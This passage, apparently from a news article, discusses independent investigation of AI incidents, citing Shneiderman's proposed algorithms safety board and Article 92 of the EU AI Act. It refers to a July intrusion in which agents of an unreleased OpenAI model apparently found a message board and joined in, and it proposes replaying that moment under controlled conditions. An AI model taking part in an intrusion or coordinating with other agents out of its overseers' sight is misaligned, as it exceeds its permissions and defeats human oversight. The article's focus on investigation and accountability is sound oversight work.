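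Some critics of the OpenAI arrangement want a law requiring developers to admit outside investigators after any incident above a certain severity. The investigators would have access like the NTSB's and full control over what they publish. The general idea dates back to at least 2017, when the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board.

The European Union already has a related power. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model and its source code. But the article is meant for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks. It also concerns models on the European market, and the model behind most of the July intrusion was never released.

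That model still exists in OpenAI's encrypted storage. An investigator with the authority to run it in a sealed environment could replay the moment when an agent found the message board. The investigator could give the agent an impossible task in some runs and a solvable one in others, and count how often it joined in under each condition.
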